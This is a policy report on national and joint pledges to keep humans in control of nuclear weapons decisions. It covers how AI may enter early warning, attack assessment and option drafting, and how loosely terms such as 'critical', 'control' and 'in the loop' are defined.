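# Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons use: what they constrain and whether they can be verified

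## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where AI enters it

Most of the world's nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that humans, not artificial intelligence (AI), will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The best known of these human-control pledges is the one that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed for the United States and China in November 2024. In the United States, the president alone makes the decision. But a president who had to answer a missile attack would know of it only through satellites, radars, computers and staff officers, and would choose among options that other people had prepared. If software detected the missiles, rated the attack as real and drafted the options, and the president then picked one, the state would have kept its pledge to the letter because the president gave the order. How much judgement the president exercised, however,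 would depend on what happened during the warning, the intelligence assessment and the drafting of options.

The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes the same problem outside the nuclear field. It says that AI systems in command centres sort and rank information before anyone sees it, and so shape which options commanders regard as feasible.

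### The decision and the machinery under it

American doctrine has separate names for the decision process and for the equipment and people that serve it. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, through established lines of command. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is what the president exercises that authority with: the sensors, networks, facilities, people and procedures through which nuclear forces receive warning and orders. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means, and complains that people often confuse them. (Shanahan, a lieutenant general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.)

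Official usage blurs this distinction. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, gives NC3 the same five functions that Shanahan lists under NC2: situation monitoring (watching forces and events), planning, decision-making (assessment and consultation when leaders consider using the weapons), force direction (carrying out an order to fire, stop or disable) and force management (assigning, training and maintaining the forces). The distinction is still worth keeping because the pledges concern the exercise of authority, while AI is introduced as equipment. A state can replace much of the equipment without changing who holds formal authority.

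The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, and a forecast that sustaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Most of these systems also serve conventional forces, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner's *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (2025). Together they must meet the "always/never" requirement described in Cortino and Murphy's *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026). The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, whatever the conditions, and must never launch or detonate a weapon without one.

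### From sensor to launch

American infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile in the middle of its flight, and their data support or contradict the satellite data.

**Attack assessment.** The readings go into a system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment. The Department of Defense divides the system's work into four steps. Surveillance collects and reports events. Correlation combines these reports with one another and with intelligence. In the warning step, operators look at automated displays and confirm by voice with the sensor sites that the data are valid. In the assessment step, the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace defence command, uses the sensor information to judge how likely it is that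 North America is under attack. The system draws on two independent sources that use different physical principles, typically infrared and radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor is not mistaken for an attack.

Saltini and colleagues describe how early-warning systems already generate and classify alerts without human approval. This happens when the data cross a preset threshold, for example by showing a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. Only an officer, however, can declare that an attack is under way.

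**Alerting leaders.** The assessment goes out over an emergency conference call to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Military leaders tell the president what they believe is happening and explain the possible responses.

**Presenting options.** Most of the work on the options happens long before the call. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, and the regional commands nominate targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimates how vulnerable each is, and planners match weapons to the targets and then to the available bombers, submarines and missiles. A book of the finished plans reportedly travels with the president in a satchel known as the "football". According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can choose from these plans or, if there is time, ask STRATCOM to prepare another.

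The US president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Advisers may give their views, but the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. In principle, officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks legal doubts are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the arrangement was "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate.

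**Authentication.** The president proves his or her identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card called the "biscuit". This check does not test whether the warning was sound or the chosen option wise.

**Transmission.** The order passes to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, and command centres send it on as an emergency action message. Software composes the message from pre-programmed elements and authenticates it. The message travels by land line, satellite, relay aircraft and, for submerged submarines, very-low-frequency radio, so that it can still reach the forces if an attack has destroyed some of these routes.

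In the last step, crews in missile control centres, submarines and bombers carry out the launch order. In its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decision.

The public knows much less about the Russian and Chinese systems than about the American one. Saltini and colleagues describe the Russian system as similar to the American, a vast Cold War system with hundreds of nodes under a single decision-maker, which is hard to modernise because it can never be out of service. They say China has a much simpler system with no Cold War hardware to refit, so it can field new technology faster. If so, China would face fewer practical obstacles to adding AI to its NC3 than the United States or Russia would. But their description of China comes from a 2019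 report, and China has been enlarging its arsenal since then, so the description may be out of date.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe human control in terms of a loop. A human is in the loop when a system cannot act until a person approves, and on the loop when the system acts unless a person stops it. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can approve or stop it.

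This vocabulary fits weapons best. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched it to the Pentagon's categories. A weapon with a human in the loop corresponds to a "semi-autonomous weapon system", and one with a human on the loop to a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". These categories come from the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". The Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023 and changed this definition only by dropping the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

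The 2012 directive governs systems that apply force and expressly excludes unarmed, unmanned platforms. It therefore doesn't cover early-warning satellites or programs that merge radar tracks or rank a president's options, since none of these engages a target. Describing such systems as having humans in, on or out of the loop gives odd results. No person approves an automatic alert, so humans are out of the loop for the alert, or at best on it. They are still firmly in the loop for the launch, because several officers and a president stand between the alert and any weapon. Both descriptions are correct, so a government can choose the one that suits it.

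Lin (2025), who works on security and technology at Stanford University, asks in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* whether a human is still in the loop if the president is "being informed only by screens driven by GPT". He assumes that states mean the phrase to cover the launch decision, but leaves open whether they also mean it to cover the assessment of early warning or recommendations about targets. He adds that a promise to keep a human in the loop does not secure "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in the Pentagon's weapons directive. This objection seems right, because a person who approves a recommendation without any means of checking it still counts as being in the loop.

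### Rules, learned models and language models

How far a person can check a machine's output depends a good deal on the type of machine, and "AI" covers several types. Computers have been used in this field since at least the 1950s, when the air-defence system SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) used one of the first computer networks to connect the centres that controlled anti-aircraft missiles and fighters.

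Most of what followed was rule-based automation, in which computers apply conditions written by programmers. Saltini and colleagues list four automated functions in modern NC3. Algorithms combine raw warning feeds and characterise threats; other software continuously reports which nuclear forces are ready; programs in command centres display decision options and their consequences; and, once a human has decided, another program composes the launch message. Based on public descriptions, these functions work largely by preset rules. A wrong rule in a warning system is dangerous, but engineers can read it. If an alert went out because a heat reading crossed a threshold, they can check whether the threshold was too low.

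In machine learning, a training process extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of data supplied by developers, and the system applies those patterns to new cases instead of following rules a person wrote. Lin warns that people generally cannot follow the internal workings of such a system and have to infer its reasoning. He also warns that the patterns are correlations, which may be good enough unless someone needs to know the cause. He distinguishes predictive models, which forecast outcomes, from generative models, which produce new content. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are generative. They learn from text and produce text, including summaries, assessments and plans.

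A language model can affect a nuclear decision without being part of NC3. An analyst may use one for an unrelated purpose, and its output may shape a broader assessment that later informs nuclear planning. Shanahan warns that the output's source sometimes goes unrecorded. He judged the models of September 2025 "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis in support of nuclear decisions. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the claim that they are brittle needs new evidence. His criticism of their opacity is less dated because it concerns how machine learning works rather than how well a particular model performs.

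A general verdict on "AI in nuclear command" is therefore not worth much, and Lin proposes assessing each function separately. He scores the five NC2 functions against six conditions that make AI less risky, including low stakes, enough time for a human to review the output, and some way to limit the damage of a failure. Force management meets all six. Decision-making meets only one, the existence of similar commercial uses, and Lin qualifies even that. Situation monitoring, which includes early warning, has mixed scores. Lin calls the scoring a strawman, and at least one entry is debatable. He says humans have adequate time to review AI outputs in situation monitoring, which is plausible for routine monitoring of foreign forces but hard to accept for a missile warning that leaves leaders only minutes.

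### What is publicly known about AI in nuclear forces

Nearly all of the public record is American, and the Pentagon keeps much of NC3 secret. The evidence for claims about AI in nuclear forces therefore varies greatly.

The firmest evidence comes from Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of STRATCOM. In a statement to the House Armed Services Committee on 17 March 2026, he wrote that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", where they help to analyse and interpret vast streams of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech by the director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the passage (Kimball 2026). The passage establishes that the command uses AI, but not where. STRATCOM also does non-nuclear work, including surveillance and intelligence for other commands, and Correll tied the remark to a Pentagon initiative for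 an "AI-first" workforce, which could include much ordinary staff work.

Correll was a little more specific three months later, in an interview for DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026). He and General Randall Reed of US Transportation Command said that their staffs use AI and machine learning to speed up planning for routing and asset management. Reed's command also uses AI to generate options for Correll, so that Correll can develop his own sooner. Correll promised to be "very deliberate" about technology for the strategic nuclear forces and to keep a human in the loop for decision-making. The confirmed uses are therefore data analysis and logistics planning. Neither statement confirms or rules out using AI to assess an attack or draft nuclear strike options.

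AI work at the American nuclear weapons laboratories is also confirmed. Under an agreement with OpenAI, researchers with security clearances at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia test its reasoning models. Anthropic has worked with the government to evaluate the capabilities and risks of its Claude models in the nuclear domain. Saltini and colleagues count these projects among the signs that integration of advanced AI into NC3 is "highly likely" to be under way. That inference seems too quick, because the laboratories do research on weapons and their safety, and testing a language model there is different from using one in the warning system or the president's conference call.

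Plans for AI in NC3 are easier to document than its current uses. Correll's predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, told a conference in 2024 that STRATCOM was exploring all possible technologies for modernising NC3. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* reports his view that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. In his written statement to Congress in March 2025, he called AI central to NC3 modernisation, specifically in collecting and processing data, sharing information with allies, and supporting decisions. These are statements of intent, and large parts of the modernisation programme are running late.

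Other accounts of AI's role go beyond stated plans and rely on inference, some of it careful. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine sensor data to reduce false alarms, recommend courses of action within moments, and revise target lists as intelligence comes in. They acknowledge having "connected the dots" from public documents. For example, they infer from STRATCOM's stated requirements that a naval data link will probably incorporate AI, although the link's manufacturer does not mention it. Kimball likewise raises the possibility that leaders could receive a menu of countermoves devised by algorithms.

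Informed people disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear decision-making. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Unless "directly" is read very strictly, that is hard to reconcile with what Cotton had told Congress six months earlier, and harder still after Correll's testimony. A year after Shanahan wrote, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* stated that AI was already supporting intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise, though its examples came from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran.

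There is less dispute about indirect integration. Shanahan considers it "all but certain" that AI will enter the conventional and intelligence systems alongside nuclear ones, and worries that leaders may not know it is shaping the information they receive. Lin describes how AI in one country's weapons could set off another country's early-warning system. In 2008 an American warship with the Aegis combat system destroyed a satellite with an SM-3, a missile-defence interceptor. The Navy had changed the software and added instruments but left the missile itself unmodified. Aegis is highly automated, and Lockheed Martin is now adding AI to it. Lin finds it easy to imagine China's early-warning system registering an AI-driven SM-3 launch as an attack on Chinese satellites. No state has promised to keep a human in the loop for anti-satellite weapons.

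## What the pledges say and what they leave undefined

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some public statement about keeping humans in control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, quotes China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, but has no entry for Israel or North Korea. The association finds "a broad but loose consensus" in these statements for keeping a human in the loop. That description is generous, because the statements differ in what they cover. Some governments promised human control over a single decision, and others over the work of preparing for and carrying out that decision. A few spoke of nuclear weapons, or of weapons in general, without mentioning decisions.

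### Where the wording came from

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Britain published the earliest pledge in the Arms Control Association's compilation. Its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of how Britain used AI in its strategic systems, and encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar promise.

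A month later Britain joined France and the United States in a pledge with a different scope. The three countries, which call themselves the P3 when they act jointly on nuclear matters, undertook to "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. They made the pledge in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022), a working paper submitted to a review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the P3, Russia and China. The pledge is the seventh of nine risk-reduction measures listed for the conference's possible endorsement.

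The Pentagon's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, used most of the same clause in October 2022. It replaced "human control and involvement" with a human "in the loop" and specified that the decisions were the president's, to start and to end nuclear use.

In 2023 the State Department nearly extended the clause to a much larger group of states. It was drafting a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines that it invited other governments to adopt. According to Kimball, the original draft proposed that governments "should maintain" human control and involvement, and used the P3's wording for the rest of the clause. The published version omits this language, so states that endorse it take on no nuclear commitment.

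The clause appeared again in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, from a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. Nearly 100 countries took part, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The Blueprint is not legally binding and has no penalty for violations. China attended but did not sign, and Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed a shorter sentence about the decision to use nuclear weapons. The annual US defence act, which became law in December 2024, includes a provision on AI and nuclear forces (U.S. Congress, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*).

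The table below shows these texts alongside the later ones. Except for the P3 paper, the posture review and Section 1638, the wording is as quoted by the Arms Control Association. Its Russian quotations are unofficial machine translations, so they are weak evidence for fine points of Russian phrasing.

| Date | Text | Form and legal status | What humans keep | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | UK Defence AI Strategy | National strategy; not binding | "human political control" | "our nuclear weapons" |
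| July 2022 | P3 paper | Working paper for an NPT conference; not binding | "human control and involvement" | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" |
| October 2022 | *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* | US policy document; a later administration can replace it | a human "in the loop" | "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start and end nuclear use |
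| September 2024 | Seoul Blueprint for Action | Summit declaration; not binding | "human control and involvement" | Same words as the P3 paper |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement | Matching sentence in the two governments' accounts of a meeting; not binding | "human control" | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2024 | Section 1638 | Act of Congress; a statement of policy | "positive human actions" | "execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use |
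| After December 2024 | Pakistan's reply to UN resolution 79/239 | Diplomatic submission; not binding | "meaningful human control" | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" |
| November 2025 | China's arms-control white paper | Government policy paper; not binding | "ultimate responsibility" and "human control" | "all relevant weapons systems" |
| February 2026 | India's statement to the Conference on Disarmament | Diplomatic statement; not binding | "human control" | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
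| May 2026 | US report to the NPT conference | National report; not binding | a human "in the loop" | "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use |
| May 2026 | Russian report to the NPT conference | National report; not binding | "human involvement and judgment" in a "decisive role" | "the field of nuclear weapons" |

### The decision alone, or the work around it

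Biden and Xi referred only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. India's phrase is slightly broader because it also covers other decisions about nuclear weapons, such as moving warheads or raising alert levels, but it is still limited to decisions. The broad wording, which the P3 introduced, covers everything critical to "informing and executing" the decision. Informing includes warning, intelligence assessment and the drafting of options, while executing covers what happens after the leader has chosen, from the launch message to the crews' actions.

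Readers easily miss this difference, partly because of press reports. AFP opened its story on the Seoul Blueprint by reporting that humans should make "the key decisions" on using nuclear weapons. It then quoted the pledge as covering "all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment", leaving out the words about informing and executing, which extend the Blueprint beyond the launch decision.

China's record matters most here because it has endorsed only the narrow wording. It declined to sign the broad version in Seoul in September 2024 and affirmed the narrow one with Biden that November. The Chinese embassy did not immediately answer AFP's questions about Seoul, and China may have declined for reasons unrelated to this clause. Its white paper a year later called for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" in order "to prevent unauthorized actions". That wording still leaves out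 warning networks, which are not weapons systems on any ordinary reading. The stated purpose also leaves out a launch that leaders order because their warning system misled them, since that launch would be authorised.

The British and Russian statements are broad and give little detail. Britain promised political control of the weapons themselves, which suggests that ministers and not only officers must hold authority over them. The promise expressly allows AI in strategic systems and sets no conditions on what it may do there. Russia reported that human involvement and judgement are decisive in the whole "field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. In a passage of the report quoted by Kimball, Russia also called this approach "an immutable constant" in a time of technological progress. "Decisive" is a weak guarantee, because a Russian official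 could still use the word if a machine did nearly all the work and a leader made the final decision.

Pakistan noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use, supported the principle, and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. But none of the other pledges in the table contains the word "meaningful". One could also read Pakistan's appeal as advice to others, because the NPT recognises only five nuclear-weapon states and Pakistan is not one of them. Pakistan has, however, endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, including its broad wording.

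The broad wording has shifted. In 2022 the United States promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In its May 2026 report, the Trump administration promised one "for informing and executing" them. The change could widen the pledge, because an action no longer has to be critical to fall under it. It could also narrow it, because without the words "all actions", one person somewhere in the informing process might be enough. The Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation of the old policy, and the drafters may only have wanted something shorter. France's wording may have shifted in a similar way. In its 2026 report, France recalled the 2022 commitment under a heading about control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them, with no mention of informing.

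### What Congress enacted

Section 1638 is the only one of these texts that is law, and it covers less of the upstream work than the American pledges of 2022 did. The first of its two parts is a "sense of Congress", which expresses an opinion and has no legal force. In it, Congress welcomed AI as a chance to make early-warning networks and strategic communications more secure and planning more efficient, but added that "particular care" was necessary to keep AI from exposing the most critical strategic assets to compromise.

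The second part states that, as a matter of US policy, AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. Congress named three things through which it might do so: the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions. "Positive" presumably means that someone must act, rather than merely not object. If so, the principle requires a human in the loop at the execution stage, and a human on the loop, who only supervises and can intervene, would not be enough. The principle applies only after the president has decided. The policy statement does not protect the quality of the information used before then, a stage at which the first part of the section encourages the use of AI.

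In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, described it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while keeping final authorisation "firmly under human control". The second claim goes somewhat further than what Congress wrote. The policy assumes that the president makes the decisions on using nuclear weapons, and it protects the human actions that carry them out, but it does not expressly forbid a machine to decide.

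A bill now before Congress would fill that gap. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027, which bars AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The ban would be much firmer than a policy statement worded with "should", but it covers only the decision to initiate a launch or detonation. The committee did not take up Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, which would have covered the preparation of options. In mid-October it was still unclear whether the draft would become law. The full House had passed its own version of the act, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee, as Cooper and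 Burke noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

### "Critical", "control" and "involvement"

The broad wording looks much stronger than the narrow wording, but its strength depends on terms that no government has defined. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines on AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply the principle.

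The scope of the pledges depends most on what "critical" means. If an action is critical only when the decision could not go ahead without it, American attack warning would contain few critical actions, because it uses two independent kinds of sensor so that leaders need not depend on either. The government could let a program interpret the infrared data unsupervised and justify this by pointing to the radars. A broader definition would count any action in which a mistake could change the leader's decision. That would cover nearly every step leading up to the decision, including the use of software that only sets the order in which an analyst reads reports.

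The second test fits the pledge's purpose better. In the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the pledge ends a paragraph about safeguards against "misinformed, accidental, or unauthorized launch", and an upstream mistake that reaches the president can cause a misinformed launch. But the pledge does not include this test, and a government that wants a faster warning system has a reason to prefer the first.

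"Control" is ambiguous in a different way. It could mean only that a commander can switch a program off, even if the commander never looks at its output, or it could require an analyst to check each output against the original data. The P3 promised "involvement" in addition to control, so they presumably meant that a person takes part in the action rather than just standing ready to interrupt it. They set no minimum level of involvement, so a technician who forwards a machine's assessment to the next desk would count.

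The Pentagon defined "in the loop" for weapons that engage targets, so the term doesn't establish what a human must approve in an office that assesses whether an attack is real.

The P3 described their pledge as "consistent with long-standing policy", so they did not think that they were giving anything up. Early-warning systems generate alerts without human approval, as Saltini and colleagues describe, and nothing suggests that they only began to do so after 2022. The pledge therefore cannot forbid unapproved alerts. It must allow them if people step in afterwards, like the operators who telephone the sensor sites to confirm the data. That reading is sensible, but it does not specify the stage at which people must step in. A state could automate the confirmation too, and then part of the assessment, and argue each time that people still stepped in later.

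Neither the P3's clause nor the sentence in the posture review mentions AI, so both apply to any machine. A government could not escape them by arguing that its software is ordinary automation. This is one advantage they have over the American statute, Section 1638, which covers only AI and so depends on how AI is defined. Lin lists disagreement about what counts as AI among his reasons for thinking international agreements in this area unlikely, and he adds that Russian and Western views of the subject are very different.

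### Russia's objection to the vocabulary

Russia formally objected to undefined terms in December 2024, in a comment on the UN General Assembly's resolution on military AI. It accepted human control over weapons with AI as "an important constraint" and said that the human who decides to use force bears the responsibility. But it opposed putting a series of terms into international agreements because, it said, none has a clear definition in international law. The best known of these terms, as listed by the Arms Control Association, is "meaningful human control". The others include phrases about the degree of human involvement and context-appropriate judgement, and technical qualities such as predictability and explainability.

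Russia is right that these terms lack definitions, but its own 2026 report relies on "human involvement and judgment", which is no clearer. The two positions are consistent only if Russia thinks vague words are acceptable in a report it writes about itself but not in a text that others could hold it to. Other governments can say little in reply to Russia's objection, because their pledges have the same defect. In resolution 80/23 of December 2025, the UN General Assembly asked nuclear-weapon states to adopt policies "operationalizing" human control, but left them to decide what that involves.

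Lin asks whether "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment" would serve better than "in the loop", and considers it critical to discuss what "meaningful human control" means. Both phrases improve on "in the loop" in one respect, because they concern how well people judge and not merely whether they are present. But neither is ready for use. Russia rejects "meaningful human control". "Appropriate levels of human judgment" has been in the Pentagon's weapons directive for years and is now in the Senate committee's draft, yet the Arms Control Association says it "has lacked a clear definition". Scholars have proposed definitions, but no nuclear-armed state has adopted one in a pledge.

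### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

The newest statement is also the hardest to interpret. President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. His main statement, quoted in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), combines two standards. Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He later said they had agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved".

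The understanding as Bessent described it would cover a nuclear strike, which is surely a major military action, and also much conventional warfare that the Biden–Xi sentence does not cover. But its requirement is weaker, because Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas on Bessent's account a human would only need to be involved when an operation starts. In the remarks that Reuters quoted, he did not mention nuclear weapons or explain what makes an action "major".

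The public knows of the agreement through Bessent's remarks, and no written statement released after the talks included it. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His appeal covers all AI and does not single out military use, and Xinhua did not present it as an agreement between the two presidents. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that nine days after the meeting neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

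Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of the presidents' previous summit, Xi's visit to Washington in September. They include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but no pledge about human control. The sentence of November 2024 is therefore still the only published wording on human control of nuclear weapons that both governments have affirmed together. Bessent's account may describe a real and wider agreement, but without a text nobody can check a future Chinese or American system against it.

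### Four imagined systems

The narrow wording clearly rules out a machine that decides to use nuclear weapons with no human decision at any stage. To show how the wordings differ, the table below gives the likely verdict on four less extreme systems under the Biden–Xi sentence and under the P3's clause. The reasons follow the table.

| Imagined system | Narrow wording (the decision) | Broad wording (informing and executing) |
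|---|---|---|
| Attack classifier | Permits it | Bars it if nobody reviews the rating; unclear if an officer merely confirms it |
| Option generator | Permits it | Permits it if planners check the options; otherwise unclear |
| Retaliatory system switched on in advance | Unclear | Bars it on the natural reading |
| AI that relays a human's order | Permits it | Permits it if a person releases the message; otherwise unclear |

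A machine-learning program could read satellite and radar data and show the president a 97 per cent probability that an attack is under way. If a state has pledged only to keep the decision under human control, its pledge does not restrict this program, because the president would still be making the decision even if they relied entirely on that number.

Under the broad wording, judging whether an attack is real is among the actions most critical to informing a decision. If the program's rating goes straight to the president, the state has broken its pledge, unless it argues that no single rating is critical because there are other sensors. A prudent state would put an officer between the program and the president. If the officer has the radar tracks and enough time to study them, the state has kept its pledge. If the officer sees only the rating and a button to confirm it, a human is involved,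 but it is unclear whether a human is in control because the P3 never defined control.

**The option generator.** A second program takes the assessment, drafts three possible strikes and recommends one. The narrow wording again permits this, because the president chooses. Section 1638 also permits it, and its first part supports AI that makes planning more efficient. The broad wording applies, because the options inform a decision. The state satisfies that clause if human planners examine each strike before it goes to the president. In a crisis the planners may not have time, and the state could then argue that the president was the human who took part, by reading the options and picking one.

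If the leader's own choice counts as human involvement in informing that choice, as that argument assumes, the broad wording adds no requirement to the narrow one for the steps before the decision. The P3's clause makes sense only if it requires people to work on the information before the leader uses it, although the P3 did not say so.

Lin's question about a president "informed only by screens driven by GPT" combines these two systems. Under the narrow wording, the uncomfortable answer is that human control is intact, because the pledge concerns who decides, not what that person knows. The broad wording seems to forbid the arrangement if "only" is taken literally and no person has worked on what the screens show. The case is less clear if generals are also on the line. They would be involved in informing the president, and the P3's clause does not require them to know anything beyond what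 the machine showed them, but if they were reading from the same screens, the president would still have only one source.

During a crisis, a leader might switch on a retaliatory system that will fire if its sensors register nuclear explosions and it has lost contact with the leadership. Russia's Perimeter is the usual real-world comparison. Under the narrow wording, whether the state has kept its pledge depends on when the decision to use nuclear weapons takes place. If the leader made that decision by activating the system, a human made it and the state has kept its pledge. If the decision comes when the system detects that its conditions are met, a machine made it. Both descriptions are defensible, and Biden and Xi did not choose between them. Bessent's version has the same gap, since a human was involved at the start.

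The broad wording is harder to reconcile with such a system, because detecting the explosions and releasing the missiles are both critical to executing the leader's decision, and no human takes part in either. A state could reply that the person who activated the system controlled everything that followed, but that would stretch "involvement" beyond its ordinary meaning. The American pledge of a human in the loop "in all cases" is harder still to reconcile with the system. If the trigger uses AI, Section 1638 would also count against the system, because no human acts between the president's decision and the launch. The section might not cover a trigger that follows fixed rules, with a threshold for each sensor.

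**The AI that relays an order.** A president orders a strike, and a program turns the order into a launch message and chooses among the surviving radio and satellite links. The program has little discretion, and the narrow wording clearly permits its use. Compliance with the broad wording is less certain because transmission is critical to execution. If an officer releases the message, the state has complied. If the program sends it unaided, the state would have to argue that the president's order and the actions of the crews who receive it amount to human involvement in the relay.

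Section 1638 is more exact than either pledge about what could go wrong. It protects the validation of communications from command authorities, and the worst failures of an AI system that relays orders would be garbling one or passing on one that nobody gave. If crews still have to authenticate the message and act on it, they provide the positive human action that Congress asked for. It isn't clear that a state would gain much by building such a system. Lin lists shortening the time between a launch message and the launch among the uses where AI would bring only nominal or marginal benefit.

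## Early warning and intelligence fusion

The imagined attack classifier gave the president one number, a 97 per cent probability that an attack was under way. An officer would need the evidence behind that number to check it. Officers in the American warning system of the Cold War could usually get such evidence, because satellites and radars reported separately and people could compare the reports. AI could make each report more accurate, but it could also merge them so thoroughly that officers would no longer have separate reports to compare.

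Intelligence fusion means combining data from many sources into one picture of what is happening. It covers both missile warning, which takes minutes, and the slower work of judging whether an adversary is preparing to attack. Tamburrini (2023) notes that the US commission that wanted only humans to authorise nuclear use also wanted AI to assist with "early warning, early launch detection, and multi-sensor fusion".

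### From heat signal to commander's screen

A missile warning usually starts when a satellite detects heat. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the American false alarms of June 1980, describes how satellites compared each infrared signature with those of earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground gave off similar signatures, so the designers had to balance the risk of missing a launch against the risk of swamping the operators with irrelevant detections.

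A learned filter could remove more of the background without losing faint launches. But nobody can later examine the readings it discards unless engineers have arranged to keep them.

The software then classifies what remains as a space launch, a missile of a known type, or something harmless. Machine learning suits this task, but people can't read its thresholds as they can in a rule-based program. That loss is inherent in the method, whereas most of the other losses result from design choices.

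Next, a program has to determine whether the hot spot a satellite detected and the object a radar is tracking are the same missile. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, asked companies in September 2026 for AI to do this sort of matching. The office wants software that combines radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports, and finds patterns that human analysts could not. A person looking at the combined output may see that the sources agree without knowing whether they agreed independently. For example, the program might have counted a faint radar echo only because a satellite had already detected something there.

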